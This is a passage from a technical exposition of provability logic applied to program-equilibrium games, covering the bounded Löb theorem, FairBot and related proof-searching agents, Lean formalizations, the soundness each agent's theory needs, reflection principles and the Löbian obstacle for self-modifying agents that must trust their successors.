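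A small example shows that the 2016 statement is false without this condition. Let p(k) be the sentence "no number below k codes a PA proof of ⊥", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, f(k) equals k for every k, so it grows fast enough. PA also proves □ₙp(k) → p(k) for n = f(k), because if p(k) fails, then f(k) is 0, and no proof has length 0. By the theorem, PA would then prove that p(k) holds for all large k, and so prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

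FairBotₖ avoids this problem because its f(k) is k, and PA easily proves that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of lg k. The only other requirement is a bound on E that PA can verify.

### Could the threshold be a non-standard number?

In an earlier criticism, *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) accepted that the theorem might well be true but doubted that it was useful to real programs. No first-order theory can exclude non-standard models, so an agent reasoning in PA can't tell whether it is in one. Stevens argued that k̂ might therefore be one of the extra elements that these models contain beyond the ordinary numbers, in which case two FairBots would cooperate only after a search that looks infinite to us.

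The objection is mistaken because k̂ is an ordinary number. The theorem states that there is a number k̂ such that PA proves a certain sentence containing k̂. The words "there is a number k̂" belong to our description of PA, and the sentence itself has to contain k̂ as a written numeral with finitely many digits. Stevens translates the whole statement, including "there is a number k̂", into a statement about what holds inside a model. His worry would be justified if Critch had established only that PA proves "there is some k̂ beyond which p(k) holds", because PA could prove that without proving it for any particular k̂.

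FairBotₖ checks finite strings rather than working inside a model of PA, and whether a string is a proof does not depend on how anyone interprets PA. Non-standard proofs, which Stevens also discusses, do not affect FairBotₖ either. If k is a standard number, all proofs of at most k characters have code numbers below some standard bound, and every model of PA contains only standard numbers below that bound.

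Non-standard numbers do matter to the gap that Sol found. In some non-standard models, one of the extra elements codes a "proof" of ⊥, and the function f in the example above drops to 0 beyond that element. So PA cannot prove that f grows fast enough, even though f does so on all the ordinary numbers.

### Checking the theorem by machine

Two recent projects have formalized this subject in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine programs and all 45 pairings between them, including each program against itself. It first proves the outcomes by hand, then presents an automated pipeline that turns an ordinary-language description of a strategy into a Lean theorem about its outcome. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 results without help. According to Levine, the project also proved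 a version of Critch's theorem, though in a proof calculus built for the purpose.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) do the same for an actual extension of PA. They add two constants, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. They prove the bounded Löb theorem only for f(k) = k, so the condition missing from the 2016 version doesn't matter here. Critch assumed that E(n) is proportional to n, whereas they prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of lg k.

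The proof of that bound takes up 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean. AI models wrote most of them, but Lean's kernel checks every proof. A sceptical reader still has to trust the logic library the project builds on and check that ten basic definitions, such as those of a program and a proof's length, match the intended concepts.

### Other agents with limited search

Critch and colleagues call FairBotₖ DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They pair it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. If the theory is sound, CUPODₖ defects only against opponents that defect, so it never exploits anyone. When k is large, two copies of CUPODₖ defect against each other, just as copies with unlimited search do.

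They left open what happens when FairBotₖ meets CUPODₖ. Duclaux and colleagues settle this for their theory with a symmetry argument. Their axiom does not specify which constant is 0, so exchanging the two constants throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. FairBotₖ looks for a proof that CUPODₖ cooperates, and CUPODₖ looks for a proof that FairBotₖ defects. Exchanging the moves turns each search into the other, so either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBotₖ would have proved that CUPODₖ cooperates while CUPODₖ defected, which is impossible in a sound theory. Both searches therefore fail at every k. By default, FairBotₖ then defects and CUPODₖ cooperates, so FairBotₖ exploits CUPODₖ.

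The argument relies on both searches needing proofs of exactly the same length. If a theory used a longer code for one move than for the other, one search might succeed while the other failed, and the agents would then either both cooperate or both defect.

Critch and colleagues also describe agents that look for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This is Payor's first rule, A ↔ □(A → B), with a length limit. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. In one of their examples, DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is a mistake and that, for large k, DIMCIDₖ defects against everyone. Adding a few characters to a proof that DIMCIDₖ defects gives a proof that if it cooperates then its opponent defects, because the "if" part is false.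 DIMCIDₖ therefore defects whenever its defection has a short enough proof. By the bounded Löb theorem, it follows that it defects whatever its opponent does.

The table compares the outcomes of some of these pairings with those the rank-by-rank method of the earlier sections gives for agents with unlimited search. The first agent's move is listed first, and both agents in a pairing have the same limit k.

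| Pairing | Unlimited search | Limit k, for large k |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot against CUPOD | D, C | D, C |
| FairBot against DIMCID | D, D | D, D |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | C, D | C, C or D, D or C, D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C or D, D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C, C | C, C or D, D |

The last three rows are uncertain because they depend on proving that a search fails. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot, which required PA+1 when searches were unlimited. When searches are limited, PA can always prove that a particular search fails, but the proof may be longer than k characters.

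Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof search limited in length must sometimes fail to prove a true statement. They describe a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against a copy of itself. The program cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory is sound, the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects against its copy is therefore true but has no proof of at most k characters.

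Whether the failures that matter to PrudentBot have short enough proofs is connected to an open question in logic. For each n, PA can prove that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least n^ε characters for some ε > 0, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that decides whether about n characters are enough. If PrudentBotₖ succeeds in its test of FairBotₖ, then about n characters are enough. Among twelve of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, 9 of the 78 pairings remain undecided for the same reason.

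One could instead give PrudentBot's second test a much higher limit than its first, high enough for a proof that goes through every string the opponent might check. This should restore cooperation in principle, but the number of strings grows exponentially with k.

Duclaux and colleagues also used their verified outcomes to study which programs players would choose. For a set of eight programs, including FairBotₖ, CUPODₖ, CooperateBot and DefectBot, they calculated the equilibria of the game in which each player picks one program, possibly at random. In some equilibria both players always cooperate. Each player in these equilibria chooses FairBotₖ with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. They also simulated populations in which more successful programs spread. Every run ended in full cooperation when they assumed that proofs of failure do not fit within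 the limit, and about 96 per cent did when they assumed the opposite. These figures depend on which programs are in the set, although three other sets gave similar results.

In a variant of this setting, each program is given only a probability distribution over which program it might be facing, instead of its opponent's code. The corresponding version of FairBotₖ cooperates if the programs it can prove cooperative have a high enough total probability. Unlike the original, it can be exploited, because the actual opponent may not be one of those programs.

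### How large must k be?

Critch's theorem guarantees that k̂ exists but does not give its value. The machine-checked version does not give it either. Parts of that version use Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a sentence has a proof if it holds in every model but gives no bound on the proof's length.

By a rough calculation, the known bounds guarantee cooperation only for very large k. If E(n) is n¹⁶ and s is (lg k)² as before, then E(s) is (lg k)³², which stays below k only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Two FairBots may well cooperate at a much smaller k, since the exponent 16 is only an upper bound and one could choose s more carefully. But nobody has proved a practical figure.

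Levine lists this as the open problem MAIS-01. He asks how many symbols the shortest proof of φ can require when □φ → φ has a proof of k symbols. With a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard theory, one could calculate a search limit sufficient for two given programs to cooperate. As a first step, he suggests implementing the search in a weak theory for two specific agents and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate. One could then check whether this limit grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions.

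Even if k̂ were modest, the agents would still have to find the proof. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, so no computer could check them one by one. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what their programs do instead of running them. Critch and colleagues point out that real theorem provers use heuristics to guide their search, and expect their own results to hold for these provers too. But the proof that two FairBots cooperate assumes that each finds a proof whenever one exists within its limit. A heuristic search may miss some proofs, so the argument applies only if the search reliably finds the ones that matter, including the one that the theorem itself supplies.

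## What cooperation and safety each require of the proving theory

Most of the results so far assume that both agents search for proofs in PA and that PA is sound. Under these assumptions, FairBot cooperates with other FairBots and no opponent can exploit it. If FairBot instead uses a theory with a false axiom or a hidden contradiction, it may still cooperate with other FairBots, but it can lose its protection against exploitation.

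### Cooperation needs a shared core

Suppose one FairBot looks for proofs in a theory T and another looks for proofs in a theory U. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". According to a remark by Barasz and colleagues, the two cooperate if there is a third theory S, for which Löb's theorem holds, such that T and U both prove everything S proves and S can prove that they do. They do not spell out the argument, but it adds only one step (line 3) to the usual proof for two FairBots:

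| Line | S proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □_T B → A, and □_U A → B | The two definitions |
| 2 | □_S(A ∧ B) → (□_S A ∧ □_S B) | A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each |
| 3 | (□_S A ∧ □_S B) → (□_U A ∧ □_T B) | What S proves, U and T prove too |
| 4 | □_S(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem |

S thus proves that both agents cooperate, and we can conclude that they really do without assuming that S is sound. Since S proves B, so does T, so the first FairBot, which searches for a T-proof of B, finds one and cooperates. The second FairBot does the same with A. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) assumes at this point that the theory is sound, but a FairBot acts on a proof in the theory whether or not its other theorems are true.

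Barasz and colleagues give an example where the two theories contradict each other. One FairBot uses PA + □⊥, which adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the other uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. Here S can be PA. Both theories extend PA, so every PA proof is also a proof in each of them, and this fact is provable in PA. The two FairBots therefore cooperate. The contradiction doesn't prevent this because the proof that they cooperate uses neither of the added axioms.

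We can check this by world rank. A proof of B in PA + □⊥ amounts to a proof of □⊥ → B in PA, so the two definitions become

> A ↔ □(□⊥ → B)
>
> B ↔ □(¬□⊥ → A).

Both A and B are true at rank 0 and remain true at every higher rank, although no rank satisfies both extra axioms.

The argument in the table works even if U is inconsistent, because an inconsistent U proves everything, including everything S proves.

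### When PA cannot recognise its own axioms

Line 3 requires S to verify that its theorems carry over to T. Whether S can do so depends on how the FairBot's code describes T's axioms. Two descriptions may pick out the same axioms even if PA cannot prove that they do. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) notes that different descriptions of one theory can even give its provability predicate different modal laws.

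A fairly natural example is slow provability, which Henk and Pakhomov (2016) study in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*. PA is the union of a sequence of theories IΣ₁, IΣ₂, IΣ₃ and so on, each of which allows induction for a wider class of formulas. The slow theory includes IΣₙ only if a certain extremely fast-growing function F has a value at n. F has a value at every n, so the slow theory proves exactly what PA proves, but PA cannot prove that F always has a value. In some models of PA, PA proves a contradiction and the slow theory does not, so PA cannot prove that the slow theory proves every theorem of PA.

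A FairBot that uses the slow theory still cooperates with an ordinary one, because S can be much smaller than PA. IΣ₁ is enough for Löb's theorem and can be axiomatized by a finite list. It belongs to the slow theory because the computation of F(1) halts. The statement that it halts is a true Σ1 sentence, so IΣ₁ proves it and can therefore verify that its own theorems are also theorems of the slow theory. The same reasoning applies to any two theories that contain IΣ₁, provided that a computer can list each agent's axioms from the agent's description of them. Each of the finitely many axioms of IΣ₁ then has a proof in both theories, and IΣ₁ can verify those proofs.

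This can fail only for a description from which no program could directly list the axioms. Feferman (1960) constructed such a description in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*. He later explained in *My route to arithmetization* that it names the longest consistent initial segment of PA's axioms. A sentence counts as an axiom only if it is an axiom of PA and no contradiction follows from the axioms up to that point. If PA is consistent, every axiom passes this test, so the description picks out PA itself.

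The theory described in this way is consistent whether or not PA is, and PA can prove this. Gödel's second theorem does not rule this out, because Feferman's general version of it covers only descriptions in Σ1 form. His new description is not in that form, since recognising an axiom means knowing that a search for a contradiction will never succeed. But PA cannot prove that every theorem of PA is also a theorem of the theory so described. If it could, it would also prove its own consistency.

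Let □* denote provability under Feferman's description. According to *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026), Feferman showed that predicates of this general kind satisfy necessitation, distributivity and Σ1-completeness, which means that PA proves σ → □*σ for every Σ1 sentence σ. However, *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018) points out that □* does not satisfy all three derivability conditions, so internal necessitation must fail. Σ1-completeness does not guarantee internal necessitation, because □*φ is not itself a Σ1 sentence. In this respect □* resembles some of the Rosser predicates discussed with Payor's lemma.

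Let FB* be a FairBot that uses □*. The definitions do not determine whether FB* cooperates with a copy of itself. If p is the statement that it does, they give only p ↔ □*p. PA proves this equivalence when p is replaced by 0 = 0, and also when p is replaced by 0 = 1, because PA proves that 0 = 1 has no proof in the sense of □*. But FB* does cooperate with an ordinary FairBot. Let A be the statement that FB* cooperates and B the statement that the ordinary FairBot does, so that A ↔ □*B and B ↔ □A.

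| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B | Definition of FairBot |
| 2 | B → □*B | Σ1-completeness, since B is equivalent to the Σ1 sentence □A |
| 3 | □*B → A | Definition of FB* |
| 4 | □A → A | Lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | A | Löb's theorem for ordinary provability |
| 6 | B | Necessitation from line 5, then line 1 |

So a shared core that can verify its own inclusion is sufficient for cooperation but not always necessary. Here only one of the agents needs to use ordinary provability, because that agent then cooperates exactly when a search succeeds, and the fact that a search succeeds carries over to FB* in any case.

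### Safety needs truth

An opponent X exploits a FairBot that uses T if and only if T falsely proves that X cooperates with it. How sound T must be to prevent this depends on what kind of statement "X cooperates" is. In what follows, T contains at least as much arithmetic as PA.

If X halts and returns D, T proves that it does. If the FairBot cooperated, T would also prove that X returns C. T would then be inconsistent, because it can prove that X does not return two different moves. Consistency is therefore enough to protect a FairBot against every opponent that halts. PA + □⊥ is consistent if PA is, so a FairBot that uses it is safe from such opponents even though the theory proves that PA is inconsistent.

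Duclaux and colleagues require all their programs to halt against each other, and they derive FairBot's safety from the soundness of their proof system. Their system is sound, but consistency would have been enough for this result.

A weaker condition is enough when proof length is limited. Suppose FairBotₖ finds a proof of at most k characters that X cooperates, but X actually defects and T proves this in d characters. Together, the two proofs give a contradiction of little more than k + d characters. A contradiction in T is therefore harmless to FairBotₖ if its shortest proof is much longer than that. If T has a contradiction with a short proof and k is large, FairBotₖ can derive anything from it and cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot. A FairBot with an unlimited search and an inconsistent theory always cooperates with everyone.

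Opponents that may run forever are more dangerous. A program that never halts counts as defecting, so "X cooperates" is a Σ1 sentence. If X runs forever, this sentence is false, but a consistent T may still prove it.

An opponent might search for a contradiction in PA and cooperate only if it finds one. PA + □⊥ has an axiom stating that a contradiction exists, so it proves that this opponent cooperates, and a FairBot that uses this theory cooperates too. But the opponent searches forever, which counts as defecting, so with Howard's payoffs the FairBot gets 0 and the opponent gets 3. If we limited the opponent's search to a million steps, it would halt and return D, and the FairBot would be safe, because PA + □⊥ can prove that the first million steps turn up nothing. The axiom implies only that the unlimited search finds a contradiction eventually.

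Against programs of this kind, a FairBot needs a Σ1-sound theory, which never falsely proves that a program halts and cooperates. If T is not Σ1-sound, it proves that some search succeeds when it doesn't, and a program that runs that search and cooperates if it succeeds exploits the FairBot. This requirement depends on counting a program that never halts as defecting. If such a program counted as cooperating, the only way to defect would be to halt and return D, and consistency would again be enough.

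A FairBot whose theory T is Σ1-sound is safe against every modal agent, including those with more complicated conditions. WaitFairBot, for instance, cooperates only if one search fails and another succeeds. Any combination of such conditions can be rewritten in the form "for every number x, a certain search that depends on x succeeds". If T proves a statement like this, it also proves that the search succeeds for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each of these is a Σ1 sentence, so they are all true because T is Σ1-sound, and therefore the general statement is true too.

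The definition of Barasz and colleagues allows other opponents too, since it counts any formula of arithmetic with one free variable as an agent. FairBot is safe against all of these only if T is sound. If T proves a false sentence φ, then the agent that cooperates exactly when φ is true exploits FairBot. Their definition therefore requires their assumption that PA is sound, although many of these agents are not programs that anyone could run.

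A theory can be Σ1-sound without being sound. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound". If PA is sound, this axiom is false, but the new theory is still Σ1-sound. Suppose it proved a false Σ1 sentence σ. Then PA + ¬σ would prove that PA is Σ1-sound. Since PA + ¬σ also has ¬σ as an axiom, it would prove that PA does not prove σ, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA + ¬σ. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + ¬σ would then be inconsistent, which is impossible because all its axioms are true. So a FairBot can use this unsound theory and remain safe against every program and every modal agent.

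| FairBot's theory | Opponents that cannot exploit it | Example that meets no higher standard |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | Only those that cooperate with it anyway | PA with the axiom 0 = 1 |
| Consistent | Also every program that halts | PA + □⊥ |
| Σ1-sound | Also programs that may run forever, and all modal agents | PA with the axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound" |
| Sound | Every agent definable in arithmetic | PA |

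The two FairBots whose theories contradict each other show why cooperation and safety should be considered separately. They cooperate, but if programs may run forever, they are not in equilibrium. The player facing the FairBot that uses PA + □⊥ could switch to the program that searches for a contradiction in PA and get 3 instead of 2. If programs must halt, the player cannot use that program, and the pair is in equilibrium.

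### Which FairBots PrudentBot accepts

Despite the additional check it makes on its opponents, PrudentBot can favor a FairBot with an unsound theory over one with a sound theory. It follows from the definitions that PrudentBot cooperates with the FairBot that uses PA + □⊥, which is unsound, and defects against the one that uses PA+1, which is sound.

PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. A FairBot using a theory T cooperates with DefectBot only if T proves that DefectBot cooperates. Since T also refutes this, T can prove it only if T is inconsistent. The FairBot therefore meets PrudentBot's second condition exactly when PA+1 proves that T is consistent.

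PA+1 proves that PA + □⊥ is consistent, because PA proves that this theory is consistent if PA is, and PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom. The FairBot passes the second test, and it passes the first by the usual circular argument.

The answer is no for PA+1, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. Both agents therefore defect, as PrudentBot and the agent that uses □□ do.

The calculation by world rank confirms this. In the table, FB(T) is the FairBot that uses the theory T.

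| First agent against second | Equivalent sentence | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB(PA + □⊥) against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FB(PA + □⊥) | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| FB(PA + □⊥) against PrudentBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| FB(PA+1) against DefectBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FB(PA+1) | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |
| FB(PA+1) against PrudentBot | □□□⊥ | C | C | C | D |

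PrudentBot takes no risk by cooperating with the first FairBot, since its own first test protects it. Against the second FairBot, it gets 1 instead of a possible 2 because that FairBot's theory is too strong for PrudentBot to prove consistent. Adding the true axiom ¬□⊥ to PA gives a theory whose consistency is harder to prove than PA's, while adding the false axiom □⊥ does not.

*Is there only one FairBot?* lists the FairBot over PA+1 among the rank 0 agents that are unexploitable and cooperate with themselves but are not equivalent to FairBot. A reply there, about the agent that uses □□, points out that an agent can be unexploitable without being *provably* unexploitable in PA+1. The same is true of the FairBot over PA+1. If PrudentBot ran its second test in PA+2, it would accept both FairBots but still reject a FairBot that uses PA+2.

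The result of the test also depends on how a theory is described. Henk and Pakhomov report that PA cannot prove the statement "the slow theory is consistent", and that this statement is weaker than the ordinary consistency of PA. If PrudentBot ran its second test in PA plus this statement, it would cooperate with the FairBot that uses slow provability and defect against the ordinary FairBot, although the two FairBots' theories prove exactly the same sentences. FB*, which uses Feferman's description, would pass the second test even in PA, since PA proves that FB*'s theory is consistent under that description.

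### Testing the opponent without DefectBot

PrudentBot's second test asks how the opponent treats somebody else. Hobson objects to this in *Yet More Modal Combat*, because an opponent that found itself facing DefectBot might notice that something odd was going on and care more about investigating it than about the game. He proposes an agent that only considers how the opponent treats the agent itself, but does so in two theories, a weak one W and a strong one V:

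1. If W proves that the opponent cooperates, defect.
2. Otherwise, if V proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Any reasonable W proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so Hobson's agent defects against it. When the agent plays a copy of itself, step 1 should find nothing. If it did find a correct proof, one agent would defect while the other cooperated, and the second agent's V would have proved something false. If V is strong enough to prove that step 1 fails for both agents, only step 2 remains, and the match reduces to FairBot against FairBot. With PA as W and PA+1 as V, both copies defect at world rank 0 and cooperate at every later rank, so each copy's cooperation is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

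If V proves a false statement, an opponent may be able to exploit the agent. If W does, the agent only defects more often than it should, and if W is inconsistent, the agent always defects. Hobson assumes that none of the theories ever proves a false statement, but suspects that he could assume less. A commenter suggests assuming only soundness for Δ2 sentences, which include all combinations of statements that a search succeeds or fails. By the argument given above for modal agents, this assumption is no stronger than Σ1-soundness.

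A more serious problem is that the agent refuses to cooperate with plainly cooperative partners. One comment points out that if W is PA, the agent and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other, because the FairBot cannot prove that step 1 fails. Another comment generalizes this. Suppose the agent cooperates with a FairBot that uses T. Since the agent is unexploitable, the FairBot must also cooperate, so T proves that the agent cooperates. T must then prove that W does not prove the FairBot's cooperation, and hence that W is consistent. The agent therefore cannot cooperate with FairBots whose theories cannot prove W's consistency, a restriction the commenter thought went too far.

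But even a partner that can prove W consistent will not get the agent's cooperation. If a FairBot cooperates, the statement that its search succeeded is a true Σ1 sentence. W therefore proves that statement, and Hobson's agent defects at step 1. This holds even if W is Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory without induction that Hobson suggests, because it too proves every true Σ1 sentence. So for any such W, the agent cannot reach mutual cooperation with any FairBot, with PrudentBot, or with any program that halts and returns C. The agent's copies are an exception because their cooperation depends on a failed search, and W need not be able to prove that the search failed. But a copy that actually ran this search without a limit would never reach step 2.

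Hobson also suggests a version with limited search, where W and V are the same theory but step 2 allows much longer proofs, long enough to check every string that step 1 might have found. This version always halts. It may also cooperate with a FairBot that has a large enough limit, since the proof that this FairBot cooperates may be too long for step 1. But the agent still defects against any opponent whose cooperation has a short proof, so it cooperates only with partners that are hard to predict.

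## Why a theory cannot certify its own proofs or those of an equal

An opponent can exploit FairBot if FairBot's theory proves something false, but FairBot never has to prove that everything its theory proves is true. An agent that hands a task to another program often has to prove something like this about that program's theory. The agent can see from the code that the program acts only on what it has proved. To conclude that what the program has proved is true, the agent needs the soundness schema for the program's theory, which consists of all sentences □φ → φ.

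Suppose both programs use the same theory T. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves. If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove this soundness schema for every φ, because proving the instance for ⊥ would let it prove ⊥. Here, one theory *trusts* another if it proves the other's soundness schema. A consistent theory never trusts itself. It also never trusts a theory that it can prove to be at least as strong as itself, since it would then trust itself too.

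### Local and uniform reflection

Logicians call such schemas reflection principles. The version above is *local* reflection, with one axiom for each sentence φ. *Uniform* reflection has one axiom for each formula φ(x):

> For every number x, □φ(x) → φ(x).

Here □φ(x) means that the theory proves the sentence we get by writing the numeral for x into φ.

Local reflection is much stronger than consistency. For PA, the instance for ⊥ is ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. The instance for □⊥ is □□⊥ → □⊥. Together they imply ¬□□⊥, the consistency of PA+1. Continuing in this way shows that PA with its own local reflection schema added proves the consistency of every theory PA+n in the tower.

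Uniform reflection is stronger still, as Goodstein sequences show. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1, the term after that from replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. The numbers usually become enormous, but every sequence eventually reaches 0. Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this general fact. PA can, however, prove it for each starting number separately, and can prove that all these separate proofs exist. Uniform reflection allows the step from "for every x, PA proves that the sequence from x reaches 0" to "for every x, the sequence from x reaches 0".

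Adding local reflection to PA does not let it prove that processes as slow as Goodstein's always finish. If φ has a proof, PA already proves □φ → φ. If φ has no proof, □φ → φ follows from the true statement that φ has no proof, and adding true statements of this kind to PA does not help it prove that such processes finish.

If an agent does not know which of three actions another program will take, three instances of local reflection are enough. If the program can take any of infinitely many actions, the agent needs uniform reflection to cover them all in one proof.

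### Progressions of theories

We can add the soundness schema for T to T as new axioms. If T is sound, then so is the new theory, which proves the soundness schema for T but, by Löb's theorem, not its own. To repeat the step, let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. The union of all these theories, T_ω, proves reflection for each of them but not for itself, so T_ω₊₁ adds reflection for T_ω, and so on. The subscripts are ordinals, which continue past the counting numbers.

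Alan Turing studied progressions of this kind in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, to find out how much of the incompleteness Gödel discovered they could remove. He found that they remove a great deal of it, but in a disappointing way. For any true sentence φ stating that some search never succeeds, we can define a theory S by adding the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on in turn, while checking more and more of the search. If the search ever succeeds, we add the axiom "S is consistent" instead.

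Since φ is true, this never happens, and S is just T_ω. But if φ were false, S would contain the statement of its own consistency and so would be inconsistent. PA can prove this implication, so a theory that adds the consistency of S to S proves φ. We learn nothing from this proof, because anyone who knows that S is consistent already knows φ. Feferman showed in 1962 that, with uniform reflection and well-chosen descriptions, a progression can prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Here too, choosing the right description takes knowledge that the theories do not supply. No theory in the progression proves its own soundness.

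### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff extended this problem to agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted an agent that could approve a successor much like itself, which could approve another, and so on, as identical tiles cover a floor. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved in a theory T that the action achieves its goal. Its successor follows the same rule and also uses T.

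The parent can inspect the successor's code and prove that if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, the parent also needs □safe(b) → safe(b), but by Löb's theorem T proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

One might reply that the parent should work out what the successor will do and check those particular actions. But the successor is supposed to be an improvement. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it must reason about them in abstract terms. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work took place.)

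The obstacle also arises without a successor. Suppose an agent that uses PA finds a theorem-proving machine, establishes that the machine also uses PA and works correctly, and sees a useful lemma on the machine's display. The agent can prove that the lemma has a proof in PA, but it can't infer the lemma from that, even though it could use the lemma if it had found the same proof itself.

James Payor's 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* uses a small problem of Slepnev's that makes the obstacle easier to examine. A program is asked either whether it would like chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. We want it to take the chocolate and to accept many successors, but no chain of successors may lead to a program that refuses the chocolate. Call X *good* if every program takes the chocolate in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each program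 accepts the next. It follows that X is good exactly when it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

Let X₀, X₁ and X₂ be programs that take the chocolate. Each accepts a program Y exactly when it finds a proof that Y is good. X₀ searches for proofs in the theory T₀ (which is PA), X₁ in T₁ and X₂ in T₂. X₁ accepts X₀ because T₁ proves that X₀ is good. T₁ proves that X₀ takes the chocolate, and that if X₀ accepts Y, then T₀ proves that Y is good. T₁ then uses reflection for T₀ to derive that Y is good. The reflection must be uniform because Y could be any program. The same argument one level higher shows that X₂ accepts X₁.

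At the lowest level, X₀ cannot accept a copy of itself. Let R be a program that refuses the chocolate. If PA proved that X₀ is good, it would prove that X₀ never accepts R, and hence that PA does not prove R to be good. Since PA proves that R is not good, PA would then prove its own consistency. The same argument establishes every "no" in the table, provided that the theories are consistent.

| | Accepts X₀? | Accepts X₁? | Accepts X₂? |
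|---|---|---|---|
| X₂, using T₂ | yes | yes | no |
| X₁, using T₁ | yes | no | no |
| X₀, using PA | no | no | no |

The line X₂, X₁, X₀ lasts three generations and loses one level of trust at each step. X₀ can't approve another program that reasons as well as it does, but it can still accept simpler successors. It accepts a program that takes the chocolate and accepts no successor, and one that takes the chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself, the counterpart of CliqueBot. It can also accept agents that use the weaker theories IΣₙ from the previous section.

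Starting higher in the hierarchy does not help much. An agent that uses T_ω can accept one that uses Tₙ for any finite n, but once it picks an n, only finitely many steps remain. The number of steps is finite from any starting ordinal, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

If proofs are limited in length, each generation of agents loses proof length instead of logical strength. For any particular limit k, PA does prove that whatever has a proof of at most k characters is true. But the obvious way to prove this is to check every string up to that length, so the parent needs a far larger limit than its successor.

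How much this matters for real machines is uncertain. Yudkowsky, announcing the paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, admitted that solving its problems might not carry over to realistic self-modifying systems, but said that research has to start somewhere. MIRI doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but studied such proofs because it knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's point that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. A later section considers such agents.

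### Trust without end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the soundness schema for the next. Each theory is PA plus a conditional version of that schema. The nth theory has as axioms that the next theory's theorems are true if the number n does not code a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, no number codes such a contradiction, and the nth theory can prove this for n by a finite calculation, so it also proves the schema without the condition. But none of the theories can prove that the condition holds for every n, which blocks the usual argument that they are inconsistent.

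All the theories in the sequence contain PA and are consistent, but they also prove that ZF is inconsistent. Any endless sequence of this kind proves something false, as the *procrastination paradox* shows.

Someone has to press a button at least once, on whichever day. Agent 0 is in charge on day 0, agent 1 on day 1, and so on forever. Each agent has its own theory, which proves, for every sentence φ, that if the next agent's theory proves φ, then φ. An agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will press it. Let P(n) be the statement "agent n or some later agent presses the button", and let □ₙ stand for provability in agent n's theory.

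| Line | Agent n's theory proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent n+1 presses the button, or □ₙ₊₁P(n+2) | Agent n+1's rule |
| 2 | □ₙ₊₁P(n+2) → P(n+2) | Trust in the next theory |
| 3 | P(n+2) → P(n+1) | Meaning of P |
| 4 | P(n+1) | Lines 1 to 3 |

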